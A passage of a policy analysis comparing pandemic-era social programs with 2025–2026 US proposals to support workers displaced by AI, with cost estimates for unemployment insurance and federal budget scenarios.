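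Clegg and colleagues argue that path dependence is too broad to explain why governments expanded some programs and bypassed others. They studied short-time work, unemployment insurance and means-tested support in the five largest countries in Western Europe. In their account, governments expand a program when it is well established and politicians of all parties accept it. Otherwise, governments create a temporary program, which is easier to withdraw. A temporary program tends to be generous if it helps businesses and middle-class voters, as furlough did, and meager if it helps the poor. Italy's emergency payment for poor households, for instance, had such complicated procedures that only about 40% of eligible households received it.

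This explains the difference between furlough and Universal Credit better than path dependence does. But the theory did not predict how much Germany would expand its basic income support, or that Britain would do nothing for contribution-based unemployment insurance. Clegg and colleagues suggest that politicians' attitudes to those programs had already changed. They may be right, but if researchers can revise their estimate of a program's political support after seeing what happened to it, the theory becomes hard to disprove.

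Béland and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that responses reflected earlier policies "at least in part". In *Social Policy Responses to COVID-19 in Canada and the United States*, Béland, Dinan and colleagues (2021) find that Canada acted faster and more comprehensively than the United States. They attribute this to political institutions and agreement between parties as well as existing programs. For example, Canada's federal government runs employment insurance itself, so it could replace the usual rules directly, whereas the United States would have needed 53 separate agencies to reprogram their computers.

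The preference for temporary programs may not carry over to AI job loss. In 2020 politicians expected the emergency to end, so it was an advantage that a benefit could be withdrawn. If AI displacement lasts, people will need support for longer, and a program that is easy to end will be less useful to them.

### Whether Spain counts against the prediction

Among these four countries, Spain's minimum income is the best candidate for a new program that outlasted the pandemic emergency. It created a national entitlement with its own eligibility rules and is still in force. Mäntyneva and colleagues count it among the new measures, and Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that it contradicts their expectation that programs created in the pandemic would be temporary.

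Spain's two governing parties had promised a national minimum income before the pandemic, in their 2019 coalition agreement, and the regions had already been running smaller versions. The pandemic made existing gaps more obvious and the reform more urgent. In France, by contrast, it held back a reform already under way, as the government postponed planned cuts to unemployment insurance and later introduced a weaker version.

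Earlier proposals do not make Spain's program an adaptation, however. Almost every law has earlier drafts, so if these were enough to confirm path dependence, almost no new program could count against it. The regional schemes are better evidence that the program was an adaptation, since the national benefit did the same kind of job. But if Spain had been following the easiest path, we would expect it to have given the regions more money. Instead, it set national rules and payment levels, and accepted months of delay to do so.

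Spain therefore counts against the prediction, though less clearly than American unemployment insurance did in 1935. In both cases the earlier programs were small (one state's law in the United States, regional schemes in Spain), so few officials or recipients had a reason to defend them against a larger program.

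## US proposals on AI job loss in 2025 and 2026

Some American bills on AI job loss are older proposals with a new justification. Similarly, Spain's governing parties had promised a minimum income before the pandemic made it more urgent. None of the main American bills had become law by early December 2026, so they show the proposals Congress has ready, which may differ from what it enacts.

Some of these proposals are extensions, which would use an existing program to pay more people, pay them more, or pay them for longer. Others are layers, which would add new benefits that depend on an existing program. A few would create new programs, and only these would count against the prediction if they passed and lasted.

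### The Wyden bill and its predecessors

In October 2026, Senators Ron Wyden, Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren published a draft bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, had negotiated the 2020 pandemic supplements for his party. "Americans feel the looming fear of AI job losses," he said in the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

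Wyden and his colleagues had written most of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) before AI became the reason for it. Of its 33 sections after the title, 29 cover the same subjects as the 29 sections of a bill that Wyden and Bennet introduced in July 2025, and the other four are new.

They earlier cited the pandemic as their reason. Senator Michael Bennet's summary of the 2025 bill, *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), argues that the emergency programs of 2020 did nothing to prepare unemployment insurance (UI) for the next recession. Wyden made the same argument for a 2023 version and had backed a similar overhaul in 2021. The table shows how far back the main provisions go.

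| Provision of the 2026 bill | In Wyden's bills since at least |
|---|---|
| At least 26 weeks of regular benefits in every state | 2023 |
| Benefits of 75% of former wages, up to a state maximum | 2023 |
| Payment for the first week of unemployment | 2023 |
| Extra weeks that start automatically when unemployment rises | 2023 |
| An allowance for jobseekers whom UI does not cover | 2023 |
| A state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage | 2025 |
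| Transition Wages for displaced workers who retrain | 2026 |
| A pilot program of scholarships for retraining | 2026 |
| New rules on which jobs a claimant has to accept | 2026 |
| A change to how UI affects the Earned Income Tax Credit | 2026 |

Some of these ideas are much older than Wyden's bills. Michele Evermore of the Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, pointed out in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that bipartisan commissions recommended such reforms in 1980 and 1996. The automation commission of 1966 and President Nixon in 1973 also wanted national minimum benefits.

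The senator's reuse of his own draft is weak evidence about institutions in general, since any office would rather revise a bill than start again. The draft's content is better evidence, because most of it would fix gaps in unemployment insurance that hurt people who are out of work for any reason, using the same tax credit that Congress used in 1935.

### A benefit floor enforced by the 1935 tax credit

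The 2026 bill would add its minimum standards to the conditions a state has to meet before its employers can claim the credit against the federal unemployment tax. At today's rates, if a state refused to comply, its employers would pay $420 a year per worker instead of the $42 they pay with the full credit. States would have until January 2028 to change their laws, a year later than in the 2025 version.

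The bill would set the weekly benefit at 75% of the worker's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter, or at the state maximum if that is lower. Someone who earned $1,000 a week would get $750. In a state with an average weekly wage of $1,200, the maximum would have to be at least $800, so someone who earned $2,000 a week might get only 40% of their pay. Benefits would still rise a lot in the least generous states, but accountants and programmers worried about AI would gain less, relative to their pay, than a warehouse worker.

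State taxes on employers would still fund regular benefits, so employers in low-benefit states would face the largest tax increases. Under the 2025 version, the federal government would pay the whole cost of extended benefits instead of half, and also pay for the jobseeker allowance.

Extended benefits would depend on automatic triggers. In the 2025 version, a state could offer 13 extra weeks if state or national unemployment averaged 5.5% over three months, or if the national average rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. The extra weeks would rise to 26 at 6.5% unemployment, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%.

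These triggers suit a recession better than a slow loss of jobs to AI. If national unemployment started at 4.5% and rose by 0.3 points a year, it would never rise fast enough to set off the half-point trigger and would take more than three years to reach 5.5%. It would take even longer if many displaced workers stopped looking for work.

### The jobseeker allowance

Wyden's jobseeker allowance is the provision that best fits the evidence of weak hiring, though it was unrelated to AI when he first proposed it. It would pay people who are looking for work but don't qualify for unemployment insurance, including the self-employed and people entering the labor force for the first time. The 2023 and 2025 bills set the allowance at $250 a week. Under the 2025 bill, it would last 26 weeks and could last longer when unemployment was high.

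Under the 2025 rules, applicants had to be at least 19 or have finished high school, and they had to be available for work and actively looking for it. They did not have to explain why they had no job. A graduate who had applied widely and received no offers could therefore collect up to $6,500 over the 26 weeks. The same graduate would have been ineligible for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

The allowance would also top up very small UI benefits. Suppose a student earned $1,000 in their best quarter and $1,500 over the year, the lowest earnings that would qualify for UI under the 2025 bill. Their weekly benefit would be about $58, and the allowance would add $192.

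This part of Wyden's bill comes closest to a new program. It has its own eligibility test and federal money, and people could qualify without ever having paid into UI or worked for an employer who did. But it uses UI's work-search rules, and the amount people receive depends on the benefit that a state calculates, so it is still a layer, though an unusually independent one. It would cost up to $6.5 billion for every million people who collected the full 26 weeks.

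### Transition Wages and the tax on data centers

The 2026 bill's clearest response to AI is Transition Wages. These would give people displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Income support could last up to two years in total. Twenty-six weeks of regular benefits, 52 of extended benefits and 26 of Transition Wages would add up to that, but only when unemployment was very high.

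Transition Wages resemble the allowance that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid to people in training, but for jobs lost to technology instead of imports. Officials might have to establish why each person lost their job, which was TAA's hardest problem. The rest of the bill avoids this problem because it pays people whatever the cause of their job loss.

In August 2026, Wyden also suggested an excise tax on data centers and an end to some of their tax breaks (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). The October draft would remove accelerated write-offs for equipment, research credits and incentives for investing in poor areas, and the excise tax would fund aid for workers.

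Unlike unemployment insurance's payroll tax, this tax would still raise money when AI replaces a company's staff, because the AI runs in a data center. However, the tax and the benefits are in separate bills, so Congress could pass the tax and spend the money on something else, or pass the benefits without the tax and leave them to compete with other programs for funding.

### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

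Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona first proposed his AI Horizon Fund in a policy roadmap, *Kelly Releases AI for America*. He warned that the United States could have 12 million job transitions by 2030 and proposed that leading AI companies pay for the response. In September 2026, he introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would set up a dedicated federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

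The fund would be new, but much of its money would go to familiar purposes. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, quotes the Reverend Al Sharpton listing job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose jobs "through no fault of their own", the same condition that unemployment insurance (UI) sets for eligibility. The bill's supporters include the president of the Teamsters union and Gina Raimondo, whose nonprofit RAISE US has several AI companies among its backers.

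A trust fund could protect the money better than an annual budget does, but only if the White House is required to create it. The White House declined to create one for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

### A revival of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Of these proposals, Representative Linda Sánchez's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) is the most direct extension of an existing program. It would restore Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) as the law stood on June 30, 2021, the day before service workers lost eligibility, and correct many of the faults that had kept people out.

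The bill would let one worker file a petition, instead of the three required under the old law. It would delete the word "importantly" from the 1974 test, so imports would only have to contribute to a layoff. Workers could qualify even if their firm's sales stayed flat instead of falling. The Labor Department could collect workers' email addresses and phone numbers from employers and hire former colleagues to tell them about the program. People who finished training while unemployment was at least 5.5% could get up to 26 more weeks of income support while they looked for work.

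But the bill's rules on which groups of workers qualify still require a connection with trade, and they do not mention AI or automation. A call center worker could get help if the employer moved the job to Manila, but not if the employer replaced the worker with a chatbot. Some workers displaced by AI might qualify anyway, for example if a foreign company used AI to win their American employer's customers.

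### Bills that would pay for jobs

Two bills go furthest beyond existing programs because they would create work. Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act would fund temporary jobs for the roughly 2 million Americans who are long-term unemployed (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). Eligibility would depend on how long people have been out of work, so they would not have to prove that AI caused their job loss.

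A House bill would tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and spend the money on jobs in areas including housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The bill appears to be H.R. 10044. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, companies that develop or sell access to large models would pay about 2% on tokens or 3% on the value of transactions. At 3%, a company with $10 billion of taxable sales a year would pay $300 million. The rates would go up if unemployment rose.

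Because its rate would rise with unemployment, the tax would automatically bring in more revenue when job losses grew, as long as companies kept selling AI services. UI has no such trigger for revenue. The tax would also make AI more expensive when unemployment was high, which the sponsors may consider an advantage.

Under the bill, state and local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits would compete for the money in 17 fields. Congress also used local governments and nonprofits to provide public service jobs in the 1970s. But the bill would create a new program, because no current federal program does this on a large scale and the bill has its own tax and purpose.

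### What Congress and governments have offered employers

Many of the other bills concern training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, proposed tax credits for companies that train and hire workers in partnership with colleges, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). Tax credits need no new agency because employers would claim them on returns they already file, but some of the money would go to companies that planned to hire and train the same people anyway.

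A November 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would require large companies to report to the Labor Department layoffs caused by AI. New York collects similar information through a checkbox on layoff notices. Neither measure pays anyone, but a government would need such records to help only workers displaced by AI.

The president can also adapt programs without a vote in Congress. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Labor Department help states identify dislocated workers in industries that AI was changing. It also recommended guidance on how states could use their existing Rapid Response funds, which normally help people after a layoff announcement, to train workers before they lose their jobs. Both steps would use the retraining system created in 2014 and money Congress had already approved, so they would be easy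 to take but could not expand the system much.

RAISE US is bypassing the federal government. It has more than $500 million for education and training and will start in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). This is a substantial sum for pilot programs, and their results could show states which courses work before Congress pays for them on a larger scale.

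### Union-run insurance and other outside designs

Think tanks have mostly proposed expanding existing programs. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a center-left group, would guarantee a national minimum unemployment insurance benefit, extend it automatically when layoffs rise, modernize job centers and create federal wage insurance. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that very large job losses would require other policies as well.

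A few proposals would insure people specifically against losing work to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes AI Displacement Insurance, which would combine income support with retraining. The article argues that companies will automate to stay competitive, reducing people's wages and spending and pushing other companies to automate too. If that is right, the damage would spread well beyond the workers AI replaced directly. A restaurant worker who lost a job because office staff stopped buying lunch would also need help, so the argument for the insurance is also an argument against limiting it to AI. Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has published a costed plan for what he calls transition insurance (*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, 2026).

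*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes the most unusual design. Unions and similar organizations would run their own unemployment funds once the government had certified them. Each worker could choose a union fund or the state's. The union funds would provide benefits, retraining and help finding a job, and the state would transfer enough money to them to cover the benefits. Employers, workers and the federal government would all contribute.

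Hertel-Fernandez describes this as a layer on the existing UI system, but it has a political purpose that UI never had, which is to increase union membership. American union membership has fallen from about a third of workers in the 1950s to one in ten. Signing up for insurance would bring people into contact with unions even if their workplace had none, and some would join. Membership is much higher in countries such as Sweden and Denmark, where unions have long run unemployment funds.

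This is a deliberate attempt to create policy feedback. Unions that ran the funds would still have a strong reason to resist cuts after their members found jobs, unlike the people who received the expanded benefits of 2020.

The same feature would provoke opposition. Employers would have to pay into funds that their unions controlled, and workers in most states would have to contribute for the first time. States would also have to set the transfers carefully, because if people in unstable industries were more likely to choose a union fund, an average payment per worker would leave that fund short of money and the state's fund with a surplus. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it. That is encouraging for a plan few people have heard of, but a real campaign by employers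 would be a harder test of public support.

### Would these benefits keep people out of work?

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Mike Solon, a former adviser to Senate Republicans, object that such safety nets leave workers idle. The objection has some force against Wyden's bill. Suppose AI displaces someone who earned $1,000 a week, and the best job they can find pays $800. Taking that job would raise their weekly income by $300 if their benefit were $500, but by only $50 if they received the $750 benefit in Wyden's bill. AI may force many people to accept lower pay, so this choice could be common.

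Long-lasting benefits can draw people out of work, as unemployment benefits for older workers did in Finland and disability benefits did in the Netherlands. But the $600 supplement of 2020 had only a small effect on job search, partly because few employers were hiring. Wyden's longest benefits would also be available only when unemployment was high, and people would have to keep looking for work to receive the allowance. The risk would be greater if Congress left generous benefits in place for years while jobs were plentiful.

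The objection is weaker against retraining. Retraining keeps people out of work in the short run, but Hyman found that TAA trainees earned more over the following decade. The objection does not apply to wage insurance, which Third Way's plan includes, because only people who have taken a job receive it. If Gramm and Solon are right about incentives, that is a reason to spend more of the money on wage insurance and less on a 75% benefit, at least while lower-paid jobs are available.

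### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it builds on | Who would pay | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden: minimum standards and extra weeks | UI | Employers; federal government for extra weeks | Extension | Draft published |
| Wyden: jobseeker allowance | UI's work-search rules | Federal government | Layer | Draft published |
| Wyden: Transition Wages | UI and retraining | Intended source is a data center tax | Layer | Draft published |
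| Kelly: AI Horizon Fund | Training and the safety net | AI companies | Layer with a new fund | Introduced |
| TAA Modernization Act | TAA as of 2021 | Federal government | Extension | Introduced |
| Van Hollen: Ready to Work Act | No current program of this kind | Federal government | New program | Introduced |
| Token tax for jobs | Grants to local bodies | AI companies | New program | Introduced |
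| Liccardo: employer tax credits | Business tax returns | Federal government | Layer | Introduced |
| AI Action Plan: retraining guidance | Job centers and Rapid Response | Existing federal funds | Extension | Recommended in 2025 |
| New York's AI checkbox | Layoff notices | No benefit to fund | Extension | In force |
| Hertel-Fernandez: solidarity insurance | UI | Employers, workers and federal government | Layer | Outside proposal |

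Only two of the eleven proposals would be new programs. That fits the prediction, though the list is not a random sample and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Kelly's fund would count as new if it set its own benefits and decided who received them.

The proposals would change who pays for the help much more than who delivers it. Wyden, Kelly and the sponsors of the token tax all want AI companies or their data centers to contribute, while UI's original tax falls on all employers. A new tax is easier to add to an old program than a new benefit, because the Treasury can collect the tax without any change to the states' computer systems. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and put the proceeds of an AI tax into a public wealth fund.

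### What might become law

An introduced bill is weak evidence of what Congress will enact. A senator can easily propose almost anything, and most bills never get a vote. The 2025 UI bill made no progress after the day Wyden introduced it, according to congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation. Legislators in the minority also have less reason to compromise, because they do not expect their bill to pass as written. Congress may therefore change less than the bills propose.

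The proposals could also understate it. In February 2020, nobody had a bill ready to pay every unemployed American an extra $600 a week, and Britain had no furlough scheme until March. In an emergency, legislators look for something that agencies can deliver within weeks, which may not be what they proposed when they had more time.

The AI-related bill that did pass, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, was a bargain that speeds up permits for energy projects and makes large data centers pay for the electricity and grid upgrades they need. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*), and Congress had approved it by December 1 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*).

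One sponsor estimates that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission lines over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy. So Congress is willing to charge the AI industry for some of the costs it creates. But the industry got faster permits in return, and voters could see the problem on their electricity bills. Displaced workers are harder to identify, and supporters of a benefit for them have not offered the industry anything comparable.

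The November 2026 election improves the chances of Wyden's bill, but it still isn't likely to pass. When he published it, Republicans controlled the Finance Committee and could ignore it. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, when Wyden is in line to become the committee's chairman. He will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress. As chairman, he could hold hearings on it and bring it to a committee vote.

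The bill would then normally need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The named sponsors of the 2023 and 2026 versions are all Democrats except Sanders, an independent who votes with them. Proposals for national benefit standards have failed since the 1940s, partly because they would raise employers' taxes in states that Republicans often represent. Training money, employer tax credits and reporting rules have a better chance of passing because they cost less and leave the states in control.

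A sudden rise in unemployment could change that. Trump signed the expansion of UI in March 2020, and Republican senators accepted it because millions of people were losing their jobs at once. If that happened again before states had time to meet Wyden's standards, Congress would probably pass another temporary supplement.

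## What severe AI scenarios would require of existing programs

If unemployment jumped and Congress passed another supplement, states would add it to the unemployment insurance (UI) benefits they already pay. Most unemployed Americans don't receive those benefits. In late February 2026, 1.85 million people were on state UI, while 7.57 million were unemployed that month, according to *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. That puts the recipiency rate, the share of unemployed people who receive UI, at about 24%.

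Some unemployed people do not qualify for unemployment insurance (UI), and many others never apply. Monroe cites an official finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible people did not apply in 2022. Confusing rules and complicated applications are among the reasons. Changes in UI enrollment also vary widely by state. During 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points in both Oregon and Florida, but the number of people on UI rose by 18% in Oregon and fell by 13% in Florida.

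### Two years without a $2,000-a-week job

The average UI benefit is about $465 a week in fiscal 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*. That is 37% of median full-time pay, which DWM's *USBLS Announces Unemployment and Wage Rates* (2026) gives as $1,251 a week. Benefits replace a smaller share of higher salaries because every state caps them.

Suppose a Californian earning $2,000 a week loses their job to AI and finds no work for two years. They lose $208,000 in pay. California pays at most $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700, which is 5.6% of the loss. The worker would receive 22.5% of their former pay for six months and nothing for the remaining eighteen.

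The table shows the same calculation for other states, based on the rules in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).

| State | Weekly benefit for this worker | Maximum weeks | Share of two years' lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | $1,001 | 26 | 12.5% |
| New York | $869 | 26 | 10.9% |
| California | $450 | 26 | 5.6% |
| Mississippi | $235 | 26 | 2.9% |
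| Florida | $275 | 12 | 1.6% |

Thirteen weeks of Extended Benefits, which are available only when unemployment is high, would raise the share of lost pay recovered in California to 8.4%. Senator Wyden's bill would help more by requiring a maximum benefit of at least $800 a week in a state where the average weekly wage is $1,200. This worker would then recover 10% of the lost pay in 26 weeks, or 30% if unemployment were high enough for all 52 extra weeks in the 2025 version of the bill.

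### What 10% unemployment would cost

The American labor force is about 170 million people, so 10% unemployment would mean 17 million people out of work. The table estimates how many would receive UI and what it would cost at the current average benefit. The last column assumes that 40% of unemployed people receive UI, since that share tends to rise when many experienced workers lose their jobs at once.

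| | February 2026 | 10% unemployment, 24% receive UI | 10% unemployment, 40% receive UI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 7.6 million | 17 million | 17 million |
| People receiving UI | 1.9 million | 4.2 million | 6.8 million |
| Unemployed people without UI | 5.7 million | 12.8 million | 10.2 million |
| Annual cost | $45 billion | $100 billion | $164 billion |

The method is rough but reasonable. It gives $45 billion for current conditions, close to the $41 billion in regular benefits that the Labor Department expects states to pay this fiscal year.

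States began 2026 with $75.3 billion in their unemployment funds, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026*, and they collect about $45 billion a year in taxes. Each state has its own fund, but if states could pool this money, it would last about 16 months if benefits cost $100 billion a year and less than eight months if they cost $164 billion. Only 18 states hold the recommended minimum, enough for a year of benefits in a typical recession, compared with 31 just before the pandemic. California has $20 million in its fund and owes the federal government $21.4 billion, so it would have to borrow more almost immediately.

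The federal unemployment tax would not fill the gap. It applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, about 11% of the median full-time worker's pay, so it raises only about $7.3 billion a year, mostly for administration. California and Florida also tax only the first $7,000 for their own unemployment funds, while Washington taxes the first $78,200. In 28 jurisdictions the limit can rise each year without a new law, according to EY's *State unemployment insurance wage bases and tax rates for 2026* (2026). Elsewhere, legislators have to vote to raise it.

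Low reserves in state funds also stop legislators from expanding benefits to keep up with changes in the labor market, according to research by Alex Hertel-Fernandez cited in the Niskanen Center's *Back to the Base-ics*. This is negative policy feedback, because low taxes leave a state with a weak fund, which then becomes a reason to keep benefits low.

Paying the average benefit to all 17 million unemployed people would cost about $411 billion a year. The federal government spent roughly that much on extra unemployment benefits in 2020. It could borrow that much again for a year or two, but if unemployment stayed high, it would need a permanent source of funding.

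### When each rule fails

Unemployment insurance (UI) was designed for experienced workers who lose a job and soon find a similar one. Each of its main rules suits them but fails under particular conditions.

| Rule | When it fails | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants need enough past wages | AI reduces entry-level hiring | Graduates who have never had a job |
| Applicants must have recently lost a job | Employers leave vacancies unfilled, or clients stop buying | New jobseekers and the self-employed |
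| Recipients must look for work | There are too few suitable jobs, or a new career needs long training | People who search without success or cannot start a course |
| Benefits stop after a set number of weeks | Finding new work takes years | People whose occupation has disappeared |
| Taxes on payroll fund the benefits | Employers replace workers with AI | State funds, which lose revenue as claims rise |

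Graduates fail the first two tests, though a part-time job in college may help a little. In California, someone who earned $1,300 in their best quarter can meet the wage test, but the benefit would be only about $50 a week, and they would still need to have lost the job through no fault of their own. Lowering the wage requirement would therefore do little for graduates. They need something like Wyden's jobseeker allowance, which requires people to be looking for work but not to have lost a job.

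Unemployment claims can also stay low when hiring is weak. There were only 209,000 new claims in the week ending August 8, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). This is consistent with few layoffs, but it doesn't measure how many more graduates would have found work if employers were hiring normally.

The time limit is already too short for many people. In April 2026, 27.4% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for about half a year or more, according to official figures in Multi-Housing News' *2026 Employment Update* (2026). The effects of losing an occupation to technology can last much longer. Ten years after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

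Time limits can get people back to work sooner, though, because they search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. This matters less when jobs are scarce, as they were in 2020. A state that measured hiring as well as unemployment could keep a short limit when employers are hiring and extend it when they are not.

The payroll tax is the hardest rule to fix within UI. If a company replaces ten workers with AI, it saves about $420 a year in federal unemployment tax. Raising the $7,000 limit on taxable wages per worker would strengthen the funds for an ordinary recession, but their revenue would still depend on employment.

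### Four scenarios for the federal budget

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) contains the best available estimates of what AI could do to the federal budget. It starts from the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in thirty years. It then adds four possible effects of AI, without estimating how likely each one is.

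| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Effect on work | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth, through both wages and capital | 49 points lower |
| 3. Jobs disappear and others emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point and labor force participation down 1 point within a decade | The richest fifth, through both wages and capital | 49 points lower |
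| 4. Permanent job loss | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points and participation down 4 points over 30 years | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt is measured here as a share of GDP, so a reduction of 49 points still leaves it at about 126%, higher than today.

In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Social Security, for example, raises current retirees' pensions in line with prices, even if wages are growing faster. Higher tax revenue accounts for only 2 points. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually let most other kinds of spending keep up with GDP.

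The second scenario reduces debt more because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households. The third has roughly the same effect on debt because Dynan and colleagues assume other workers make up for the lost labor. They leave out the cost of means-tested benefits for people who lose their jobs, so the real reduction would be smaller.

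### Why twice the growth does not reduce debt further

The fourth scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth as the second, and its GDP ends up 35% higher than CBO projects, compared with 16%. Yet debt falls by 49 points in both, because all the extra income in the fourth goes to owners of capital, and the tax system takes a smaller share of it.

Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of 15% on the extra capital income. They assume that half of this income comes from new investments that earn just enough to be worth making. Tax breaks for investment lower the rate on this half to about 10%. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits. A company pays 21% tax on such profits, and its shareholders pay about 9% on what is left, for a combined rate of 28%. The two rates average 19%, which the researchers reduce to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

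Suppose GDP would have been $100 without AI. The second scenario adds $16, of which the government collects about $4.10 at a tax rate of 25.9%. The fourth adds $35, but at 15% the government collects only about $5.30. At 25.9%, it would collect about $9.10. Over thirty years such differences add up, along with interest on the debt. At the higher rate, the fourth scenario would reduce debt by 94 points instead of 49.

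The result depends heavily on the 15% rate, which is a rough assumption. Still, the result suggests that if AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, economic growth alone may not pay for larger benefits, and Congress may need to tax capital more heavily.

### What the scenarios would ask of existing programs

In the first two scenarios, AI does not reduce employment, so unemployment insurance (UI) could stay much as it is. The third would leave about 3 million more people out of work at any given time. To help them, Dynan and colleagues suggest expanding UI, wage insurance and training. These programs suit the third scenario because new jobs emerge in it, although retraining capacity is limited.

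The fourth scenario would reduce the number of workers by 6%, or about 10 million people based on today's labor force. Helping people find other jobs would not be enough if there were too few jobs. One option is to pay people to care for children and older adults, since this work often needs little equipment and is hard to automate completely. The New Deal's public works would be a poor model because construction now needs more skilled labor and machinery.

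Congress could also lower Social Security's full retirement age from 67 and Medicare's eligibility age from 65 to free jobs for younger workers. Congress created Social Security in the 1930s partly to encourage older workers to retire. But lowering the ages would help only if employers filled the vacancies and displaced workers could do those jobs. Social Security bases pensions on past earnings, so people who spent years without work would retire on less unless Congress changed the formula.

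A universal basic income would avoid these work requirements by paying everyone. At $15,000 a year per person, it would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. Cash would also not replace the purpose and social contact many people get from work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 39% preferred a guaranteed public job or service program if AI did almost all paid work, while 31% preferred a monthly payment to every adult.

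Even the fourth scenario, which adds two percentage points of unemployment over thirty years, is mild compared with what some AI developers predict. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, have predicted that most white-collar jobs could be automated within one to five years. The fourth scenario removes about 10 million workers over thirty years, an average of about 340,000 a year. If employers shed the same number in five years, the average would be about 2 million a year.

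Job losses could be slower and smaller than those predictions suggest, because AI may be able to do a job long before an employer eliminates it, and many displaced workers would find other work. Amodei and Suleyman also run companies that benefit when people think AI is powerful. But the budget estimates do not test a fast transition. Over thirty years, many workers could retire normally while younger people chose other careers, but a five-year transition would leave many more people needing benefits and give Congress less time to change the tax system.

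### Taxing an economy where workers earn less

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study a more extreme case in which machines eventually do virtually all valuable work. They first ask how much a government could raise from taxes on wages as more of the economy's income goes to capital. In their model, the maximum is:

R/Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

R/Y is revenue from taxes on wages (R) as a share of total output (Y). α is the share of income that goes to capital, and 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when a tax lowers their take-home pay. The table uses an assumed value of 0.5 for ε.

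| Capital's share of income | Tax rate on wages that raises the most money | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 75% | 50% |
| Two-thirds | 86% | 29% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

If capital received 90% of income, taxes on wages could not raise as much as American governments now collect. Taxes at all levels of government come to about 25% of GDP, and even a 95% tax on wages would raise less than half of that.

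Total wages could still grow in dollars if AI made the economy much larger. If output doubled while workers' share halved, total wages would stay the same. Demand for human work might also keep capital's share well below 90%. Korinek and Lockwood's result is therefore a reason for caution about relying on wage taxes, but it does not mean that revenue from those taxes will disappear.

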